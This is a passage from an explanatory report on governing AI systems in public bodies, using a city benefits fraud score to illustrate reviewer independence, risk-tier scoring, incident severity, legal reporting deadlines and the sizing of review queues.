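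The comparison probably makes Microsoft look better than it is, because the company wrote its own account, while the VA's comes from inspectors whose job is to find faults. An inspector general might well find informal arrangements at Microsoft too. Still, the VA case is good evidence that an organisation can have a Chief AI Officer and an AI institute but no process owner in practice.

### How far the reviewer should be from the team

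The main reason to use an outside reviewer is that they have different incentives. Someone who has spent a year on a fraud model wants it to launch, and so do their close colleagues. A reviewer from another office can write "do not deploy this" without setting back their own work or upsetting the people they work with every day.

But outsiders know less about how the work is done. They may not know that claimants who have just moved house often have mismatched addresses, which a model could mistake for fraud. Cases queue while outsiders learn the work. DORA's surveys also linked outside approval of software changes to slower delivery.

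Embedded reviewers work inside the team, so they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, and they know which questions the team would rather avoid. The danger is capture, in which a reviewer gradually comes to share the team's interests. Even an honest reviewer who helped choose the training data in March will find it hard to call that data unsuitable in June.

The disagreement is partly about which task the reviewer is doing. Reviewers most need independence when they choose the questions and judge the answers, and local knowledge when they run the tests. Copilot Cowork's review roughly followed this division. Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied divide the work by subject. A central team handles legal and privacy questions, and local teams assess performance and fit with clinical work. When a local team assesses performance, someone outside it should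 still check the conclusion, because that is where the team's enthusiasm is most likely to show.

Several compromises try to get the benefits of both positions. The case for them rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measured results.

An embedded risk officer sits with the team but reports to someone outside it. The data platform team with a clean audit, described in the previous section, had a risk officer from the start. The officer's independence depends on who sets their pay and next job. If the product director does, the officer is in effect another member of the product team. Under M-25-21, an officer who took part in development also couldn't serve as the independent reviewer, even if they reported to someone outside the team. Embedded officers are therefore most useful for improving proposals before review, and a high-tier case still needs a separate reviewer.

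Rotation limits how long a reviewer works with the same people. US law makes the lead partner on a public company's audit step aside after five years. But rotation also loses knowledge. Suppose a reviewer who is new to benefits needs 20 extra hours to understand a high-tier case. If the city gave each of its three monthly high-tier cases to a newcomer, it would need 60 extra hours a month, and it has only 55 to spare. Moving reviewers every two years would take far fewer extra hours and still keep them from getting too close to the people they work with. Very small bodies can't rotate reviewers at all, and Parker and colleagues found governance teams of one to three people.

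Recorded dissent leaves the decision with the department but is meant to make the official who accepts the risk read the objections first. M-25-21 uses a version of this by sending the reviewer's comments to the person who signs. This takes little work and adds little delay, and an official who signed despite a clear warning can't later claim ignorance. But the memorandum doesn't require that official to answer the comments. A busy director can sign without reading them, and a reviewer who expects that may stop writing frank criticism.

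The city could fix much of this by requiring a written reply to each objection. If a reviewer objects that the vendor tested the model on another region's claimants, the reply could report a local test or explain why the difference doesn't matter. A year later, the process owner could check which overruled objections turned out to be right. Of these compromises, recorded dissent with a mandatory reply looks most worth the effort for high-tier cases, but it works only if the person reading the dissent can't harm the reviewer's career.

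### Vendor systems and features that arrive in an update

All of this assumes that somebody proposed a system, which isn't true of AI that a vendor adds to HR or finance software already in use. According to DHInsights, Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, argued that no health system can monitor all such updates. She expects hospitals to choose vendors partly by how well someone monitors the products for them.

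A vendor can watch for crashes and falling accuracy, but it can't accept the risk for a hospital or a city, because it doesn't answer to their patients or residents. The vendor also has an interest in calling a change minor. The health systems in the study by Parker and colleagues often disagreed with vendors over what counts as a "substantial change" that requires notice. Some disputes were about updates that added AI to products that previously had none.

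M-25-21 treats an update as a "significant modification" if it changes the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would now mislead people. A change in how the agency uses the system can also count. This definition is useful because it depends on whether the old evidence still holds, so a small technical change with large effects can qualify.

Suppose the fraud score flags 2% of 10,000 claims a month after launch. Investigators can read 220 files a month, so they get through all 200 flagged claims. Then the vendor retrains the model and it flags 3%, or 300 claims, which is 80 more than the investigators can read. An investigator must still read the file before any payment stops, but the investigators can no longer meet that condition without delaying cases or skimming files.

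The definition only helps if someone notices the update, and federal reporting rules leave agencies to ensure that themselves. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) acknowledges that agencies can't practicably report every use of AI in off-the-shelf products individually. Instead, they certify each year that such uses exist and list only the high-impact ones. This greatly reduces paperwork, but an agency has to know what a feature does before it can decide that the feature is high-impact, and a product outside the inventory may have no one assigned to check.

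The most practical default is for the person who manages the contract to be the system owner for any AI that appears in the product, until someone better placed takes over. The contract should require notice before AI features change, and new features should stay off until that person turns them on. If a vendor refuses, as some will, the owner can run the same few dozen test cases every month and check whether the answers change. This requires no access to the vendor's code. Either way, the contract manager needs to be able to consult the process owner, because someone who buys HR software won't necessarily recognise a significant modification.

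### Who does what for the fraud score

| Role | Holder | Main duties | Should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Head of the fraud investigation unit | Tracks false flags, checks that investigators read every file, receives the vendor's update notices | Accept the risk |
| Case reviewer | Analyst in the review office who had no part in buying or building the score | Carries out the 60-hour review and writes numbered objections | Report to the benefits director |
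| Risk accepter | Director of benefits | Replies to each objection, then signs or refuses | Choose the reviewer |
| Process owner | The city's chief AI officer | Assigns the reviewer, keeps the inventory, checks whether reviews catch flaws | Sign on a department's behalf |

The director of benefits should be the risk accepter because they are responsible both for money lost to fraud and for late payments to honest claimants. The chief information officer can vouch for the system's security but is not responsible for whether claimants are paid on time. The city manager has the authority but knows little about claims, and would probably sign whatever the director recommended.

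The city manager is more useful as a second check. If the director wants to overrule an objection that honest claimants could lose income, the city manager should have to countersign. The reviewer will need help from someone who knows benefits work. An experienced claims officer from outside the fraud unit could spend a day explaining how mistakes get into claim files.

Each role should belong to a post, and the inventory should name the post's current holder. When the head of the fraud unit leaves, the director should take over as system owner until a successor has read and agreed to the conditions of approval. The director would then hold two roles that the city meant to keep separate, so the chief AI officer should set a deadline for filling the vacancy.

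## Severity levels for proposals and for incidents

A proposal's tier determines which roles must be kept separate and whether the proposal gets one hour of review or 60. The city assigns four roles to different people for the fraud score, but could let one manager hold two of them for the memo assistant. If the benefits department could get the fraud score into the low tier, no reviewer would have time to find an objection. Much of the protection in a tiered process therefore depends on a judgement that someone makes from a form, before anyone has examined the system.

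### What a tier measures

Tiering schemes mostly use the same criteria: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, how much the system does without human involvement, and how new this kind of use is to the organisation.

Reviewers should judge reversibility by whether the claimant could get back to where they were, which is a stricter test than whether the city could change its decision. If the city holds a benefit payment by mistake, releasing it later doesn't undo an eviction that happened because the rent was late.

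The number of people affected matters because a flaw in a model repeats wherever the model is used. A caseworker who distrusts people who frequently move house can harm the claimants on her own list, but a model with the same bias would apply it to all 10,000 claims a month.

Autonomy depends on what the system does before a person steps in. The fraud score stops no payments by itself, but it determines whose file an investigator opens. Novelty makes the other estimates less reliable rather than making any particular mistake worse, because nobody in the city has yet seen this kind of system fail.

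The organisation then has to combine the answers. With a *trigger list*, a single "yes" puts the proposal in a higher tier regardless of the other answers. In a *points system*, each answer adds to a total, and thresholds divide the totals into levels.

### Trigger lists at OMB and Microsoft

M-25-21 has only two levels, high-impact and everything else. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, identifying criminal suspects, running safety-critical parts of the power grid, and deciding on benefits or detecting benefits fraud. An agency can still determine that a listed use doesn't meet the definition.

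The memorandum's minimum safeguards apply only to high-impact uses. For everything else, agencies choose their own level of review, in proportion to the risk.

The words "principal basis" leave a lot of room for argument. The decision to investigate a claimant rests almost entirely on the fraud score, because investigators never open the file of anyone the score didn't flag. The benefits department could still say that the score is only an aid, since investigators read the file before deciding whether to stop a payment. But if they agree with nearly every flag, it is hard to say what else that decision rests on.

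The factual questions that Microsoft uses to route cases also work as triggers. Under the company's re-engineered Responsible AI Standard, "core" requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in certain scenarios, such as AI agents or very advanced models. For example, its policy for sensitive interactions covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. An engineer can say whether a chatbot remembers its users from one session to the next without estimating how much harm the memory might do. The main attraction of factual triggers is that two honest people are more likely to give the same answer, and a dishonest answer is easier to expose later.

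Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 product and feature reviews, or roughly ten every working day, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews, or about two every working day. Over 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved AI agents. About 30% came from staff who build custom systems for customers, so a list covering only the company's own products would have missed many of these cases. The counts show that Microsoft can put many cases through a demanding review, but they don't measure how many cases should have had that review and didn't.

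### Canada's points system

The Canadian government has the best-documented points system. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a visa. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Any organisation, including the city, may reuse it under an open licence.

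The risk answers add up to a *raw impact score* with a maximum of 169, and the mitigation answers add up to a *mitigation score* with a maximum of 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise, the raw score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines which of four levels applies.

Each level carries duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In its 2023 text they included these:

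| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little impact | 0–25% | None | May be automatic | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

From Level II up, departments also had to tell people that an automated system was involved and explain any refusal to the person affected. Level III added training courses for staff and a plan to keep the service running if the system failed. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, so the current duties may be stricter than those in the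 table. The directive still has four levels, and expert review and human involvement still increase with the level.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live, and publish the final version. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has "Will you" questions for the design phase and "Have you" questions for implementation. A department can therefore earn mitigation points for planned measures in the first assessment, but should have carried them out by the second.

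### Scoring the fraud score

The published question list doesn't give the points for each answer. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which assesses an AI assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases, gives them for an older version of the questionnaire. Many of the questions are the same, so the estimates below use the older points where possible. The rest are guesses, and the total could easily be off by ten points in either direction.

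| Area | Questions | Maximum | Fraud score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged claimants, people trying to cheat the score |
| System | 9 | 17 | 6 | A vendor built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 | The method is secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 | Social assistance and economic interests |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 | It judges every claim, with high effects on income and dignity |
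| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 | Personal data from several sources, and training data the city didn't collect |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 93 | |

A total of 93 is 55% of the maximum, which puts the fraud score in Level III. A person would have to make the final decision, and the department's most senior official would have to approve the system. This seems about right for a tool that can interrupt payments people live on.

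Suppose the benefits department earns the 62 of 77 mitigation points it needs, for things like audit trails, bias testing, staff training and a way for claimants to challenge a decision. The 15% deduction then lowers the score to 79, or 47%, and the fraud score drops to Level II. Under the 2023 duties, a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 would fall a level in the same way.

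There is a decent case for the deduction. Departments should have some reason to build good safeguards beyond avoiding blame, and 80% is a demanding threshold. But the tier determines how closely anyone will examine the system, and nobody can know whether the safeguards work until someone has examined it. The deduction relaxes the scrutiny on the strength of the department's own answers. It also creates a cliff, because a department with 61 mitigation points gets nothing and one with 62 gets the whole reduction. The pay assistant was right at the edge. It scored 37 for mitigation, and the maximum was 46 in the older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. One point fewer would have left its raw score of 54 unchanged instead of reducing it to 46. (It was in Level II either way.)

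The city would do better to ignore mitigations when assigning the tier and credit them during the review. Reviewers who find the audit trail and bias tests sound can finish sooner and set fewer conditions.

### Why the weights matter

Adding points lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is Level II. No real system would score like that, but the example shows how little the total depends on harm. The data questions have a higher maximum than the impact questions.

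In its assessment, the pay assistant got four points for connecting to other IT systems and two for a "moderate" effect on health and well-being. The department justified the "moderate" rating by saying the tool would make staff less stressed and more satisfied with their work, so the assessment counted a benefit as a risk.

The question about the type of decision has eight boxes and a maximum of eight points, which suggests one point per box. If so, a system that decides whether someone keeps their disability benefit gets one point for social assistance, and could get another by also handling fishing licences. Another question covers the proportion of a service's clients the system will affect, but not the number. A system used on all 40 clients of a small programme therefore falls in the top band, while one used on a fifth of a service's five million clients falls in the bottom band.

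Some harms barely show up in an assessment. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the published assessment of Canada's system for sorting visa applications with applicants' Reddit posts about the process. Applicants described waiting and uncertainty as serious harms in themselves, and the researchers argue that the assessment doesn't capture them adequately. They also count only nine of the 65 risk questions as calling for a long explanation. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of applicants, and people who are still waiting have more reason to post. The finding is still relevant to the fraud score, since most of the harm to an honest claimant would come from the delay.

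Trigger lists miss cases where several moderate concerns add up to a serious one, and somebody has to think of each trigger in advance. The most practical arrangement for the city is to use points for most cases and a short list of triggers to set a minimum tier. One trigger could be that the system affects whether residents get money, housing or care and that they can't opt out. The fraud score would then be in the high tier whatever its point total, so good answers about data formats couldn't lower it.

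### Incident severity

A tier is a forecast about a system, while incident severity describes something that has already happened. If the memo assistant, a low-tier system, started showing one department's confidential personnel files to another, the city would need people working on the leak that evening.

The city could manage with three levels:

| Severity | Example | Who is called | First response |
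|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraud score holds payments before anyone has read the file | System owner, director of benefits and process owner, at any hour | 30 minutes |
| 2 | The score flags everyone who has recently moved, but payments continue | System owner and process owner | 4 working hours |
| 3 | The permit tool sends a few simple applications to the wrong queue | System owner | 2 working days |

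A response time is the time until a named person starts working on the problem. The city can promise a response time but not a repair time, because the repair may depend on the vendor.

The same fault in the fraud score can be severity 1 or 2, depending on whether claimants are losing money. The person who discovers it often won't know that yet, so they should choose the higher level when in doubt and let the process owner lower it later. Taking up a few people's evening with a false alarm is better than missing a serious fault that leaves claimants without money for rent.

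Severity scales from software operations often depend on how much of a service is down. This works badly for AI that keeps running while making poor decisions. Suppose a fault in the fraud score wrongly stops payments to five people a week. Each week it looks like a minor problem, but after a year it has affected 260 people. The city should set severity by the total number of people affected since the fault began, so someone has to work out when it began.

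Severity determines how fast people respond to an incident. A *playbook* is a plan, written in advance, that sets out what to do in one kind of incident. Microsoft formalised playbooks on 13 topics in 2025. The city could start with one for wrongful decisions, covering how to find everyone the fault affected, who contacts them, and how to pay what the city owes.

### Legal reporting clocks

Some incidents also have a legal deadline for reporting. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both set a general limit of 15 days and shorter limits for the worst cases.

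| Law | Who must report | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
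| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The European deadlines are maximums, and providers must report sooner if they establish a link between the system and the harm. A "serious incident" includes serious harm to someone's health and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory fraud score could qualify without injuring anyone. If an organisation that uses a high-risk system identifies such an incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

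SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The European reporting deadlines apply to few systems so far, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

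SB 53 places its reporting duty on companies that develop frontier models, so a Californian city that used such a model in its fraud score wouldn't have to report under it. A European city would have duties under the AI Act as a user of the system. Under both laws, the deadline runs from when somebody learns of the incident, which gives an organisation with poor monitoring more time than one that looks for problems. The city should therefore record when each fault began as well as when staff noticed it. It should also check for legal deadlines on the day it declares a severity 1 incident, since two days leave little time to find a lawyer.

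### Understated risk

The people who fill in a tiering form usually want the system, and they know it best. They can get a lower tier without lying. In the estimate above, suppose the benefits department rated the effects on rights, dignity, health and income as "moderate" instead of "high", and answered two questions about the training data confidently instead of choosing "unsure". By the same rough points, these six changes would lower the fraud score from 93 to 83, or 49%, which is in Level II before any deduction for mitigation. A reviewer would struggle to call any one of the six answers false.

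Describing a system differently can also change its severity level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning model that helps officers decide which employment-insurance claims need their attention. The model got a raw score of 30 under the older version and was rated Level I. That level may well be right, and staff check a random selection of the claims for which the model predicts no change in benefit. But the benefits department could also describe the fraud score as a way to direct officers' attention.

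Vague questions make this easier. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the Canadian tool for subjective yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high. The pay assistant's team had answered "no" to that question, although they described the people affected as particularly vulnerable. The 2025 list omits that question and includes prompts for reasons beside many of the ratings.

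The current tool still discourages departments from investigating risks, because its instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer to a question is unknown. Some questions offer "unsure" as an answer, which reduces the problem, but on others a team that never investigated a risk can get a lower score than one that investigated and found it. The GovAI Coalition's advice to choose the higher tier when in doubt gives teams a reason to investigate.

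Reviewers can also be tempted to assign a lower tier. Moving one case from the high tier to the medium tier saves the city's reviewers 50 hours, and in a month with four high-tier cases, they would exceed their capacity unless they moved one down. Deadlines put similar pressure on agencies, and several federal agencies reclassified systems around the April 2026 deadline for high-impact safeguards.

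The easiest remedy is to treat the tier produced by the questions as provisional, letting anyone raise it without explanation but requiring a signed, written reason to lower it. The process owner keeps these reasons and compares them with later incidents. This won't stop a determined department from lowering a tier, but the record will show who made the decision.

It also helps to have people with different expertise answer the questions. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum in 2024 that assessments improved when legal and subject experts worked on them with IT staff (*AI Governance on the Ground*). For the fraud score, a claims officer would know how a two-week delay affects a claimant, but the vendor's engineers probably wouldn't.

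### Thresholds that catch too much

Cautious rules can do harm as well. Suppose the city put every tool that handles personal data in the medium tier or higher. If 20 of the 45 low-tier proposals handle some personal data, each of those 20 would need ten hours of review instead of one. The month's work would rise from 345 hours to 525, but the reviewers have only 400. They would probably make up some of the difference by spending less time reviewing the fraud score.

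A good trigger separates cases that need different treatment. Most office software handles people's names, so "uses personal data" separates very little. "Uses personal data to decide something about that person" would exclude the memo assistant but still include the fraud score. The city can test a trigger before adopting it by applying it to last year's proposals and counting how many would move to a different severity level. If nearly all of those would get the same decision as before, the trigger is too broad.

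### Risk that grows after approval

A tier that was right at approval can become wrong when the tool is used differently, even if the software stays the same. A clerk handles every application that the permit tool sorts, but the planning department might later let the tool approve the simple ones by itself. It would then make decisions that it used to prepare. Staff might also start using the memo assistant to draft letters refusing benefits.

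In Canada, departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after a significant modification. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those with many clients, high volumes or a fast-changing environment. This is sound, but reviewers may miss a Level I system that now belongs at a higher level, because they have little reason to look at it.

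The city could write specific triggers into each approval, so that the system owner doesn't have to judge what counts as significant:

- The system starts to make a decision that a person used to make.
- Staff use it for a new group of people or a new purpose.
- The number of cases doubles.
- The vendor replaces or retrains the model.
- It causes a severity 1 or 2 incident.

After a trigger, the owner answers the tiering questions again, which may take half an hour if the tier stays the same. A full review isn't always needed.

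### Checking the spread across tiers

The process owner can also check the totals for signs of trouble. If high-tier proposals arrive at random, at an average of three a month, about one month in 20 should have none, and so should about one pair of consecutive months in 400. If two months in a row have none, departments have probably changed what they propose or how they describe it, and the process owner should find out which. Comparing departments can help too, since a benefits office that reports only low-tier tools is more surprising than a parks office that does.

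With a points system, the process owner can look for scores that bunch just below a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and many proposals score 48% or 49% but hardly any score 52%, people are probably adjusting their answers to get the level they want. Canadian departments publish their assessments, so outsiders could run this check on them. This check can't identify which proposals are at the wrong level, which takes an audit of a sample of cases.

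## Deadlines and the capacity to meet them

A proposal's tier sets how many hours of review it gets, but not when the review will happen. At FinCo, a low-risk prototype waited six months for approval. A deadline can prevent such delays if reviewers have enough hours to meet it. Otherwise, they will miss the deadline, rush their cases or find a reason to pause the countdown.

### What a service level has to specify

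"We review proposals within ten working days" is too vague to be a service level. Departments also need to know when the ten days start, what pauses them, how often reviewers must meet the deadline, and who is told when they miss it.

For medical devices, the FDA starts its clock on the day it receives an acceptable submission. If the first version is incomplete, the clock starts with the amendment that completes it, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. English planning authorities similarly count from the day they validate an application, as LandTech's *How Long Do Planning Applications Actually Take in 2026?* explains. This is fair to reviewers, who can't assess an incomplete form, but the applicant is already waiting while someone checks whether it is complete. The city could give its reviewers two working days to return an incomplete file. If they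 don't, the clock should run from the day the department submitted it.

The review clock usually stops while an applicant answers a question, which can hide long delays. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examined the FDA's "510(k)" reviews, which clear devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's target was 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for manufacturers to answer its questions, and it met that target for more than 90% of submissions every year from 2005 to 2010. Over the same years, the average time from submission to final decision rose from 100 days to 161. The FDA's own review time fell slightly, so the increase came from the waiting, which the target didn't count. The figures don't show who was at fault, since manufacturers may have sent in weaker files or reviewers may have asked more questions.

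The FDA and the device industry have since added a target for average total time, which includes the pauses. For submissions from the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA reported that it met the 90-day limit in 99% of cases but missed the total-time target of 124 days. The city should also set both kinds of target and publish both figures.

Reviewers can also extend the deadline. English planning authorities have 13 weeks to decide a major application, unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. The UK government's *Planning applications in England* (2026) reports that between January and March 2026, authorities decided 91% of major applications within 13 weeks or the agreed time, but only 19% within 13 weeks. Applicants can refuse an extension, but they need the authority's permission to build, so their agreement is poor evidence that they were happy to wait. According to Newark and Sherwood District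 Council, the government assesses authorities on the figure that includes agreed extensions and expects at least 60%. An authority could therefore meet that standard even if it missed the 13-week limit on every major application.

A service level also needs a percentile, such as "90% within ten working days". Departments learn more from a percentile than from an average, but it gives reviewers little reason to finish a case that is already late. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) made this point in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* about the FDA, which had to decide 90% of drug applications by the deadline. Approving a drug a week late or a year late had the same effect on the agency's score. Adding a second, longer limit that covers nearly all cases helps. For example, the FDA's device reviewers once had to finish 90% of 510(k) submissions within 90 days and 98% within 150.

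Notice of a missed deadline should go to someone who can act on it. In the city, the process owner should get a warning when a case has used 80% of its time, while there is still a chance to find another reviewer. The department should get a new date on the day the deadline is missed. The city manager, who controls the budget, needs the monthly totals.

### Why queues form when reviewers have spare hours

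The city's reviewers have 400 hours a month for 345 hours of work, but proposals can still wait because they arrive unevenly and take different amounts of time to review. If two fraud scores arrive in the same week, for example, everything behind them waits.

*Utilisation*, written ρ, is the share of the available hours that the work takes up. For the city it is 345/400, or 0.86. If proposals arrive at random and join a single queue, a standard result called the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

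average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2 × S

S is the average time to review a case. The city's 60 cases average 5.75 hours, and 400 hours spread over 21 working days is about 19 hours a day, so S is 0.30 days. C² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average, and it measures how much the cases differ in size. It would be zero if every case took equally long. For the city's mixture of 1-hour, 10-hour and 60-hour reviews, it is 5.1.

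The three terms come to roughly 6.3, 3.0 and 0.30, and multiplying them gives an average wait of about 6 working days. Small changes in the workload have large effects:

| Situation | Hours needed | Hours available | ρ | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 345 | 400 | 0.86 | 6 working days |
| 10% more cases | 380 | 400 | 0.95 | 17 working days |
| 10% more reviewer hours | 345 | 440 | 0.78 | 3 working days |
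| Medium-tier review for every low-tier case | 750 | 400 | 1.88 | Grows without limit |

The ρ/(1 − ρ) term causes the jump from 6 days to 17. Reviewers need spare hours to catch up after a busy week, and 10% more cases would cut those from 55 a month to about 20. In the last row there are no spare hours, so the backlog would grow by 350 hours every month and the formula no longer applies.

These are averages, and many cases would wait longer. In the normal month, about one case in ten would wait more than 14 working days. If the city promised to start every case within the average of 6 days, it would often break that promise.

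*Little's law* is even simpler and needs fewer assumptions. Over a long enough period, the average number of cases in a queue equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they spend there. The city gets about 2.9 proposals a working day, so a 6-day wait means around 17 proposals are waiting at any time.

Little's law is also a good check on clock-stopping. Suppose reviewers report an average of 12 working days per case, but the city has 86 open cases, including paused ones. Dividing 86 by the intake of 2.9 cases per working day gives an average of about 30 working days. If intake has been fairly steady, the average case spends the other 18 days paused.

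### Letting short cases go first

Most of the six-day wait comes from the three high-tier cases. If every review took 5.75 hours, the total work would be the same but the average wait would be about one day. A one-hour review of a memo assistant waits for days behind a 60-hour review of a fraud score.

The city can fix much of this without hiring anyone. When reviewers finish a case, they could take a low-tier proposal next, or a medium-tier one if no low-tier proposals are waiting, and start a high-tier case only when nothing else is waiting. By the same calculation, the average wait would fall to about one day for low-tier proposals and a day and a half for medium-tier ones, but rise from 6 days to about 10 for high-tier ones. The longer wait seems acceptable for a system that needs weeks of review anyway.

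But high-tier cases then take nearly all of the delay from any overload. With 10% more proposals, low-tier cases would still wait about a day, while high-tier cases would wait about 31 days. The city needs a separate deadline for each tier, because an average across all cases will look fine even while the fraud score is still waiting for review.

These figures depend on convenient assumptions. The formula treats the reviewers as one very fast reviewer who can take any case. With three people who each handle one case at a time, the wait in the queue would be slightly shorter, about 5 days on the usual approximation, but a 60-hour review would occupy one of them for more than nine working days. If only one of the three understands benefits, the fraud score has to wait for that person even when the others are free. The formula also assumes random arrivals, which is optimistic for a city because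 departments tend to submit proposals together before a budget deadline. Sick leave lengthens waits too. The real waits would probably be longer, so the figures are best for comparing arrangements.

### When the deadline passes without a decision

A deadline needs a default on expiry, because otherwise nothing happens when the reviewers miss it.

Under *deemed approval*, a case is approved if the reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline. In the United States, for example, a company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency tells it to hold off. This puts the burden on the reviewer to act in time. It suits cases where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. It is a poor fit for other cases, because they would be approved without review whenever there were too few staff. It also gives departments another reason to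 understate their risk, because a low-tier case may get through without anyone reading it.

*Deemed refusal* treats silence as a refusal. If an English planning authority misses its deadline, the applicant can appeal as though the authority had refused permission. A missed deadline therefore doesn't let anything unsafe get built, but reviewers face little penalty for being slow. Many applicants would rather agree to an extension than begin an appeal, which may partly explain why the 91% and 19% figures differ so much.

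The third option is *escalation*, in which the case moves to a named, more senior person. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department must resolve a licence application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it, with committees of increasingly senior officials in between. The threat of escalation is probably effective mainly because officials don't want to explain to the President why a routine case is unfinished. Escalation fails if the senior person gets too many cases. For example, a city manager who received 20 a month would start signing them without reading them.

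For the city, the following would be reasonable if short cases go first:

| Tier | Reviewers' own time | Total time, including pauses | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% within 5 working days | 98% within 15 | Approval on standard conditions, which the inventory marks as unreviewed |
| Medium | 90% within 10 working days | 98% within 30 | The process owner has five days to decide what still needs checking, and the risk accepter then signs or refuses |
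| High | 90% within 40 working days | 98% within 80 | The system stays off, and the city manager must find more reviewer hours or set a new date |

If a high-tier review misses its deadline, the default is refusal combined with escalation. The city manager can speed up the review of the fraud score but can't approve the score merely because the deadline has passed. Deemed refusal is also sensible when a department stops answering. If a proposal's owner leaves a question unanswered for 30 working days, the city should close the file, and the department can resubmit the proposal when it has an answer.

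### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The best evidence on whether deadlines make reviewers careless comes from the FDA. Until 1992 it had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. Then Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the FDA accepted targets. By 1997 it had to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications (those for drugs that offered a significant improvement) within six. The standard target later fell to ten months.

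*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with other drugs. According to the Harvard News Office's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn from the market over safety concerns as drugs approved after it. They were also two to seven times as likely to get a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

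The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group is small and unusual. It contains drugs that were easy to review and finished early, and difficult ones that went through extra rounds of questions, and those extra rounds might have made the drugs safer.

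The 2008 figures predate a correction to the data, so the 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, is a better guide. It first examines the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month 6 as in month 4. By month 8, the chance had dropped nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the original deadline, and when the deadline moved to month 10, so did the peak. That shift is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

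The safety results are based on 337 drugs. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 1.5 to 32. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis after matching drugs in each group with similar drugs in the other, and none of their robustness checks showed a statistically significant link in the opposite direction. Still, the FDA doesn't choose at random which reviews to finish near the deadline, and matching can only adjust for differences that the researchers measured.

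Other studies disagree, even when they cover many of the same drugs:

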